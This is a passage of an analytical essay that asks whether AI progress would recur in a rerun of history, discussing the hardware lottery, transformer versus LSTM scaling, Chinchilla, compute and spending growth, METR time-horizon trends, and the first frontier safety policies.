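Even if several groups have an idea, some may be unable to test it. DeepSeek started with a stockpile of 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was American restrictions on exports of advanced chips and had never been money.

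Wendy Chang, a policy analyst quoted in the same article, says that many of DeepSeek's techniques for saving computation were not new, but that combining them successfully was remarkable. Without the stockpile, the same researchers might have had the same ideas but been unable to train a competitive model.

The delay calculation should therefore include only groups that could afford the necessary experiments. If only two of the five other groups could, the expected delay rises from one year to two and a half. Funding is also likely to be less independent across groups than ideas. Investors may fund an approach because another company has shown it works, so removing the first success from a rerun could also remove the funding for everyone who followed.

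When a convincing test needs thousands of scarce chips, many people may have the right idea, but only a handful of organisations can find out that it works. This was less of a problem for backpropagation, which a few researchers could test on an ordinary university computer in the 1980s.

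## Whether hardware and concentrated effort chose today's AI methods

Computers influence which ideas researchers can test, so they may also influence which ideas succeed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If neural networks succeeded for this reason, a rerun of history with different chips might have produced a different kind of AI, but if they would have succeeded on any chips, different chips would mainly have changed when that happened.

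### From video games to AlexNet

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) does a few calculations at a time, very quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple ones at once. Companies developed GPUs for video games, where a computer can work out the colour of one pixel without waiting for the others. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a computer can do at the same time.

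Hooker illustrates how much the choice of chip mattered. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in images from YouTube videos. A year later, another group did similar work with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained their network, now known as AlexNet, for five or six days on two gaming GPUs. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point for deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) on GPUs.

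The main ideas behind AlexNet were much older. Yann LeCun had trained a similar kind of image network with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker thinks unsuitable hardware can delay progress for decades by making good ideas look like failures. But besides suitable chips, AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989.

Without GPUs, neural networks would probably have succeeded later and in fewer places. Google could afford to train a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, but three people at a university could not. Once GPUs existed, success didn't depend on those three people. A group in Switzerland had already won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011 with networks trained on GPUs.

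Dean (2022), who led much of Google's AI work, recounts that these successes persuaded designers to build chips that suited deep learning even better than GPUs did. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to create a market for them. So researchers can influence the hardware, but those using the most popular method offer chip makers the largest market. This is the kind of reinforcement Arthur described. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead people to neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run.

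### Why the transformer suited these chips

Before 2017, most language models were *recurrent networks*, which read a text one word at a time and update a kind of memory after each word. The most widely used type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. A transformer instead uses a mechanism called *attention* to compare each word with other words in the text, and during training a computer can make all these comparisons at once.

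The machine can determine which design is faster. Suppose a recurrent network needs one unit of work for each word in a 1,000-word text, and a transformer needs twice as much work in total. On a machine that does one unit at a time, the recurrent network takes 1,000 steps and the transformer takes 2,000. On a machine that does 1,000 units at once, the transformer takes two steps, while the recurrent network still takes 1,000. In practice the difference is much smaller, because developers can train a recurrent network on many texts at the same time.

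AI chips have made this difference more important. According to *compute governance the role of commodity hardware*, the chips' designers gave up speed on consecutive steps so that the chips could do more calculations in parallel.

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were trying to improve translation. Others had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the Google team found that they could remove the recurrent part. One reason they gave for doing so was that the model could be trained in parallel, which was faster. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

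AlexNet used an old method that happened to suit GPUs, which were made for graphics. The transformer's designers already had GPUs and chose a design that made good use of them. If a rerun had produced chips that were best at running steps one after another, researchers would probably have designed networks for those instead.

The blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) uses a similar idea to argue against Hooker's view. It attributes most of the differences between artificial networks and brains to their different hardware, and points out that both work. If so, the chips available in a rerun would greatly affect what its AI looked like, but might have much less effect on whether it worked.

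### Whether AI research has narrowed

If success attracts money and researchers to one method, AI research should become less varied. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022, first released in 2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for this trend in 1.84 million articles from a large online archive of scientific papers. They identified the AI articles, used a computer program to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and kept 557 topics after discarding vague ones.

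They measured diversity in three ways. *Balance* is higher when research is spread more evenly across topics. The *Weitzman* measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, but ignores how many articles each one has. The *Rao-Stirling* measure combines both ideas. If topic *i* has a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the research and *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, then

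diversity = the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>j</sub> × *d*<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of topics

For example, suppose two topics are at a distance of 1. If each has half the research, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It falls to 0.09 if one topic has 90% of the research, and to 0.05 if the topics are equal in size but only 0.2 apart. Klinger and colleagues treated topics as close when they often appeared in the same articles.

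Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising in 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. This is much stronger evidence that diversity stagnated than that it fell. The data end in August 2020, before ChatGPT.

Topics are also an imperfect guide to methods, so a field could settle on one method without the measures showing it. If researchers use the same kind of network to read medical scans, steer cars and translate text, the topics will look diverse even though the method is the same.

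Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 articles and found that research involving companies was less diverse on all three measures. When they compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published, the difference was statistically clear in no more than three of the nine versions they ran. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also Stanford and MIT.

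In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) explain why researchers might stay with one method even if another were better. Programmers have spent years on software such as PyTorch, which makes neural networks easy to build and train. Researchers have developed skills and intuitions for getting these networks to work. Someone who tries a very different method has to build the tools first, will make more mistakes and can expect less attention for the results. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that switching is extremely difficult.

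They also give examples of new methods that seemed better than they were. In metric learning, which trains computers to judge how similar two things are, researchers reported a decade of improvements, but very little progress remained after allowing for the extra computation. Transformers overtook an older kind of network at recognising images, partly because their developers had made other improvements to the design. Adding some of these improvements to the older networks made them competitive again on large sets of images.

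Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) warn in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks and particular types of model can reinforce each other. If researchers choose tests that suit today's models, a different kind of system may look worse than it is.

Language models are now affecting other fields in a similar way. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found that only 4.3% of the papers on AI in software engineering research question the current approach or work on alternatives to it. The rest use AI, test how well it works or help people use it. But software engineers have good reason to study the tools people use, and we wouldn't expect most of them to invent new kinds of AI.

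*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends Hooker's idea to a "software engineering lottery", in which existing skills, code and tools influence which ways of producing software with AI agents succeed. Schieferdecker presents no data to test this, and her claim is about how people use AI agents, not which kind of network the agents run on. A similar effect could favor transformers over other AI methods, though, if agents write better code for transformers because their training data contains more of it.

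### Sutton's argument and the reply to it

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, for example, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves did better than programs built around how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

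If he is right, a rerun would also favour methods that improve with more computation. They wouldn't have to be neural networks, since the chess programs that won in the 1990s relied mainly on search.

How well a method can use computation depends on the machines people have built. GPUs made parallel calculation cheap, which helped some methods more than others. A method that needs many consecutive steps might have looked just as able to use more computation if chip makers had spent the same money on speeding up those steps.

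Chip makers had a physical reason to turn to parallel computation. Single calculations are hard to keep speeding up because faster chips produce more heat, while adding processors is comparatively easy. Parallel computation would therefore probably have become cheap sooner or later in most reruns. This makes parallel methods in general more likely to win, but it doesn't favor the transformer over other parallel methods.

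The reply also leaves out part of what Sutton meant. A method can make use of more computation if its errors keep falling as computation grows, and we can measure this without knowing how fast any chip runs.

### How much the transformer improved on earlier networks

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web text and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same error. They counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so the transformer's greater speed on a GPU did not affect the comparison.

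Some error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest fell as computation, *C*, increased:

remaining error = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's error fell faster. If an LSTM uses computation *C*, a transformer can match its error with an amount proportional to *C*<sup>0.067/0.093</sup>, or about *C*<sup>0.72</sup>. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to *C*<sup>0.28</sup> and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

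| Scale of the comparison | Computation an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Test models at a high error | 7.9 times |
| Test models at a lower error | 29 times |
| Models of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Models of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early type of transformer. Dividing computation better between model size and training data reduces the computation needed by a further factor of 3.7, and other improvements reduce it by a factor of about 2.6. Including the move from LSTMs to transformers, the total reduction is roughly 3,360-fold. Because the reductions multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion at every scale, so the transformer's share tends to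 rise as models get bigger.

Estimates from published results have been lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving, or about 20% of the progress made over nine years. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a figure of 60.

These results suggest that the transformer won both because it ran quickly on GPUs and because it achieved more with each operation. But that second advantage was modest in the smallest models and grew with scale, so people needed cheap computation to benefit fully from it.

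The largest savings are very uncertain. None of the test models had more than 30 million weights, and the extrapolation to 2023 assumes that the same pattern holds for models trained with over ten thousand times as much computation. Even with the small-scale results fixed, the total saving could range from 485 to 35,860 times if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger.

Gundlach and colleagues also note that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas the machine learning community spent years learning how to scale transformers. LSTMs might do better with much more work on their settings. As a precedent, they cite a simple training procedure that researchers long believed was much worse than a newer one for transformers, until someone found settings that almost closed the gap. The LSTM they tested was a design available in 2012, so the results provide little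 evidence about newer recurrent networks.

### Newer alternatives at larger scales

Researchers have since trained several alternatives with billions of weights. Like recurrent networks, *state-space models* such as Mamba (2023) keep a memory of fixed size, but their update rule lets a GPU process many words in parallel during training. They are attractive for long texts because a transformer's attention needs much more computation as the text grows. If it compares every word with every earlier one, it makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 words, and about 100 times as many for a text ten times as long.

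*Hybrid* models combine such layers with a few layers of ordinary attention. In 2025 Nvidia released a family of hybrids called Nemotron-H, the largest with 56 billion weights. Nvidia reported that they were about as accurate as similar transformers, or more so, and generated text up to three times as fast. Moonshot AI made a closer comparison that year by training Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion weights, in the same way as a version with full attention. The hybrid, which replaces three in every four attention layers, did better overall.

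Purely recurrent networks have also improved. In 2025 a group including Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, released xLSTM 7B, an updated LSTM with seven billion weights. They reported that it performed comparably to other models of its size.

*Diffusion* language models start with a text in which every word is hidden and fill in many words at once, over several rounds. LLaDA, a 2025 diffusion model with eight billion weights, did about as well overall as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, according to LLaDA's developers. But LLaDA uses a transformer to guess the hidden words, so it replaces the usual way of generating text rather than the transformer.

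The Chinese company MiniMax tried an alternative, a large hybrid model, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025. It said that its hybrids had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scales and that the software for running them was less mature. The reasoning weaknesses count against the method itself, but immature software is the kind of disadvantage Hooker described.

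The results for these models come from their developers' own tests, and all of the models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. The results suggest that in a rerun from 2016, researchers could have settled on a somewhat different network with similar abilities. They are not evidence that a method unrelated to neural networks would have done as well.

### What a fair test would need

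Fishman and Hancox-Li think people can find out whether an alternative is better only by putting similar time and effort into it. No one is likely to repeat years of work by thousands of people for every rejected idea, but smaller tests can be fairer than most current comparisons.

A fair test would give every method the same data and the same amount of tuning. It would report time and energy as well as the number of operations, because a method that needs few operations but runs slowly might run faster on a different chip. It would also compare methods at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could do worse in small models but better in large ones, in which case researchers who test ideas in small models first would reject it before discovering its advantage.

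A test should also use more than one program for each idea. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how someone turns an idea into code. In a typical case, twelve programs based on the same description scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 questions, a difference of only two questions. Someone who judges an idea by its highest-scoring program may be crediting the idea for that program's luck.

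If a neglected method matches a transformer with a small fraction of the investment, that is good evidence that the transformer is not the only design that works. But we can't tell from a poor result whether the idea is worse or just less developed. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Some of the networks' operations ran poorly on GPUs and existing software, so we can't infer much from their limited success about how good they could have become.

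## Whether scaling trends would reappear

Even if a rerun led to neural networks again, they might not improve at the same pace. Charts of AI progress show three trends. A model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more training computation. Developers have used more computation, and spent more money on it, almost every year. Models have also handled steadily harder tasks. All three trends can look like straight lines on a suitable chart, but their causes differ. Anyone with a few chips can repeatedly test how error depends on computation, but the growth in spending has happened only once and resulted from particular people's decisions.

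### Error and training computation

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by its *loss*. The lower the probability a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text, the higher its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when a transformer had plenty of training data and time, its loss depended on its number of weights, *N*, in a simple way:

loss = (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

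Here *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large. A relation like this is called a *power law*, and it gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for training data and computation, and some held while the quantity grew more than ten-million-fold.

Other researchers had already seen this pattern. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used such curves to predict, from a program's results with a small set of examples, how well it would do with a larger one. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported power laws for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Their language models were recurrent networks, so they found the pattern without transformers. Two years later Jonathan Rosenfeld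 and colleagues at MIT published a formula that combined model size with the amount of data.

Kaplan and colleagues cited the work from Baidu and MIT, so these discoveries were not fully independent. But because several groups were measuring the same thing, someone would probably publish a scaling law for language models within a few years if history were rerun from 2017 without OpenAI.

Several theories try to explain why the loss follows a power law. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed a geometrical one in 2020. It assumes that the data vary in *d* independent ways and that a network with *N* weights divides the space of possible inputs into about *N* regions. Each region's width is then proportional to *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. If the network fits a flat surface to each region, its error there is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error.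 The loss is therefore proportional to *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. An exponent of 0.076 would mean that text varies in about 53 independent ways.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>. After the model has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining loss is the sum of the frequencies of the others, which is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of weights, the loss follows a power law in model size.

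Both theories derive the power law mainly from the structure of the data, so one should reappear in a rerun where people wrote similar text. We can't tell which theory is right by finding a power law, since both predict it. The trend also depends on how developers choose data. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that error can fall faster than a power law if developers pick the most informative examples instead of adding more at random.

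Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the regularity also held for images, video and mathematics problems. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten network designs and found that they improved at different rates as they grew, so the best design at one size was not always the best at another. In 2025 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relation between a model's error on one collection of text and its error on another depended mostly on the training data. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, made little difference to this relation.

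The smooth fall of error with computation is therefore one of the most robust outcomes in AI. The rate is less certain, and small differences in the scaling exponent have large effects. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, halving the part of the error that a model can remove takes about 1,700 times as much computation for transformers and about 31,000 times as much for LSTMs. A rerun without transformers might still have had a scaling law, but one that soon became too expensive to follow.

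### A mistake that several companies shared

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so doubling the model's size means halving the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computation should go into a larger model. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model more than five times as large and use less than twice as much data.

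In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much data. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights but did better on most tests.

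| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, in which *D* is the number of training tokens:

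loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The first number is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model size and unlimited data. For GPT-3, the limited number of weights adds only about 0.06 to the loss, while the limited data adds 0.25. OpenAI could have used the same computation to train a model with about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. The formula predicts a slightly lower loss for that model, and it would have cost less than a third as much to run. But OpenAI had collected only about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, so it would have had to find more text or use some of what it had twice.

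Hoffmann's formula also had a mistake. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that its constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well, though their corrected version still supported about 20 training tokens per weight.

Kaplan's mistake seems to have come from technical details. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule that makes adjustments smaller as training nears its end. Kaplan's team had not adapted it to the length of each run. In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed most of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team had left out the weights that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Counting differently could easily have produced better advice in 2020.

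Several companies built models that were too large for their data. In 2021, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia trained one with 530 billion weights on only 270 billion tokens. Galton's problem applies here because the companies had all read the same paper. Their choices were not independent, so their agreement was weak evidence that very large models were the best use of computation.

The mistake lasted about two years. A competitor could correct it alone and save a great deal of money, so it was much easier to escape than a keyboard layout. In a rerun, the models of 2020 to 2022 might have been smaller and cheaper to run, but the models of 2026 would probably be much the same. Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's rule closely. In 2024, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, because extra training improves a small model, and a small model is cheaper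 to run. How much extra training developers do depends on how many people use their models, which could differ between reruns.

### Training the same network again

Developers can actually carry out one kind of AI rerun by training a model again with a different *random seed*, the number that determines arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it reads its data. If they keep everything else the same, they can see how much these choices affect the result.

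*PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of this kind, which extended the Pythia family of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The researchers compared the models' test scores, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training. The results were similar across seeds, with some exceptions.

Particular skills can be far less predictable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group, depending on the random seed. When the researchers kept the same seed at every size, scores improved smoothly as the models grew for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

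*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden changes within single training runs of the Pythia models. A skill appeared when the model learned to attend to the right words. The paper cites earlier evidence that larger models are more likely to acquire a given skill.

Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of acquiring some skill. Models with the skill score 90% on a test of it, and the others score 10%. Averaged over many random seeds, the score rises steadily with size, from 18% to 34%, 58% and 82%. But the largest training runs are so expensive that a company usually does only one at each size. If the chances are independent, the skill first appears at the smallest size in 10% of reruns, at the second in 27%, at the third in 38% and at the largest in 23%. In the remaining 2–3% it does not appear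 at all. If a company moves up one size each year, the date when the skill first appears could vary by three years through luck alone.

The loss can still fall smoothly, because it averages over a huge number of skills. Someone who knew only the scaling law in 2020 could have predicted a larger model's loss quite well, but not whether the model could write working programs.

These experiments are reruns that start on the day training begins, with the same data, design and chips. They are good evidence that small accidents during training have little effect on a model's overall quality, but they can't show how a different decision by a person would have changed the field. The PolyPythias models were also much smaller than GPT-3, which had more than 400 times as many weights as the largest of them.

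### Growth in computation and spending

Computation can grow only if someone makes the chips and pays for them. Moore's law is the oldest example of steady growth in computing, and both physics and planning contributed to it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

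Physics allowed transistors to improve a great deal, and the same physics would apply in every rerun. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage together, each square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before. For about 30 years, engineers could therefore fit more and faster transistors on a chip without overheating it.

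But physics doesn't determine how quickly people make use of it. In the 1990s American chip companies began to publish a joint roadmap with targets for each new generation of chips. Suppliers of lenses, chemicals and factory machines all had to be ready at about the same time, and they used the roadmap to coordinate. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the next step. Keeping up the pace also became harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

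So a rerun could easily have had a slower Moore's law. If the number of components on a chip had doubled every three years instead of every two from 1971, when Intel sold its first microprocessor, chips would have reached their 2012 level in about 2032. AlexNet, which was trained in 2012, would then have come about 20 years later unless someone had paid for many more chips. A slowdown that large would probably need something like a weaker electronics market or less cooperation in the industry, rather than one small accident.

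Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law. Since then it has doubled about every six months, or grown fourfold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If both rates are right, increased spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from getting more computation for each dollar.

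If budgets had stayed flat, computation would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year (4/2.4). After six years, the largest training run would have used about 190 times less computation than it actually did. The growth that took six years with rising budgets would have taken about 16 years.

The early growth in spending didn't depend on any single investor. GPT-3 probably cost a few million dollars to train, which dozens of companies could have afforded, and the scaling law gave them a reason to try because it let them estimate the benefit in advance. Someone still had to believe that a lower loss would make a model more useful. But few organisations can pay for a training run that costs a hundred times as much, and they need evidence from earlier models that customers will buy the results. ChatGPT provided that evidence in late 2022. If no chatbot had become popular until 2025, companies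 might have kept their budgets near their 2022 level for several more years.

Growth can also stop before it reaches a physical limit. Passenger aircraft became faster for half a century, but no airliner has matched Concorde's speed since it retired in 2003, because too few passengers would pay for the extra speed.

Measurements of AI may now be affecting investment much as the chip roadmap did. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score on one well-known chart of AI progress. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing its upward curve. If investors treat a trend as a target, their belief in it is part of what keeps it steady. Investors might have been more cautious in a rerun where nobody had drawn that chart, or where its curve had flattened for a year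 by chance.

### How fast measured capability has grown

The chart comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, METR assumes that

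probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

The number β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

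In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The pace of growth depends heavily on the starting date:

| Starting date | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 uses estimates from the older set of tasks for models released before 2023.

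These rates lead to very different forecasts, so even within one history, "the trend" depends on which rate is chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From there, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in early 2029 at the pace since 2019, but in December 2026 at the pace since 2024.

The trend also depends partly on who measures it and how. When METR changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. If METR had chosen other tasks in a rerun, the same models would have produced a different curve.

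In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted these curves. A term in the calculation penalised steep slopes, so every curve was slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through their results reaches 50% success at a longer task length. The correction therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

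It also means the doubling times published in January are too short, but probably not by much. At the pace since 2024, horizons double every 89 days, or about seven times in 620 days. If the final horizon estimate is 20% too high, the true number is about 6.7 doublings, and the doubling time is 93 days.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) points out that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The model could do some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. One of the measure's main authors also wrote, in a post for METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the horizons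 are.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

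### When the pace changed

Epoch AI found an acceleration with a different measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% range for the date of the change is March 2023 to August 2024, and the later pace could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

Reasoning models would be the obvious cause, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, slightly after that range ends. The method may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so a sudden jump in September could have looked like a bend several months earlier. Epoch AI has also noted that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

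A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models. Separate lines matched the data best on three of four measures, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration. The three that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Developers' choices about what to train for thus affect which capabilities grow fastest, and a rerun with different priorities could produce different trends.

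With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. At these rates, if reasoning models had appeared a year later, in September 2025, the best score just before then would have been about 139 instead of 151. The same initial jump of about 5 points would have raised it to about 144. If progress had then continued at the same pace, the rerun would have stayed 7 or 8 points behind, or roughly half a year. A much longer delay seems unlikely, since DeepSeek was already working on similar methods in early 2024.

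This calculation assumes that nothing else depended on the date and that the straight lines are reliable. A straight line through 13 models from one history is weak evidence about other histories.

More recent evidence suggests that the pace has changed again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report from November on Anthropic's internal data. On the company's own index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI to develop new models, but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

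Public data are consistent with some acceleration but can't confirm it. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score of Anthropic's models rose by about 13.5 points a year between February 2024 and November 2025. Over the next six and a half months it rose at a rate of 23 points a year, but no Anthropic model beat that score before September, so the rate from November to September was only 16 points a year.

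Progress also looks slower on work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements to include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, where the length of tasks that models could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied.

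If AI does speed up its own development, the effect of an early delay depends on what else drives progress. If the pace depends only on how capable the models already are, a rerun that starts a year late follows the same curve and stays a year late. The gap in capability still widens as the pace rises, from 14 points when models gain 14 points a year to 28 when they gain 28. If the pace also depends on the price of computation, and chips keep improving during the delay, the rerun partly catches up, because its developers can buy more computation at each level of capability than developers could in actual history.

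## Whether AI safety practices would be adopted again

A rerun could produce models as capable as today's without the rules that companies now apply to them. No AI developer had published a frontier safety framework before September 2023. By December 2025, twelve had, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A rerun would probably lead to similar frameworks if these companies were all responding to the same pressures, but it might not if they took the idea from a few people who could easily have been working on something else.

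### From one proposal to twelve policies

ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, made the first proposal. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested that each developer state in advance which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, how it would test for them, and what protections it would need before going further.

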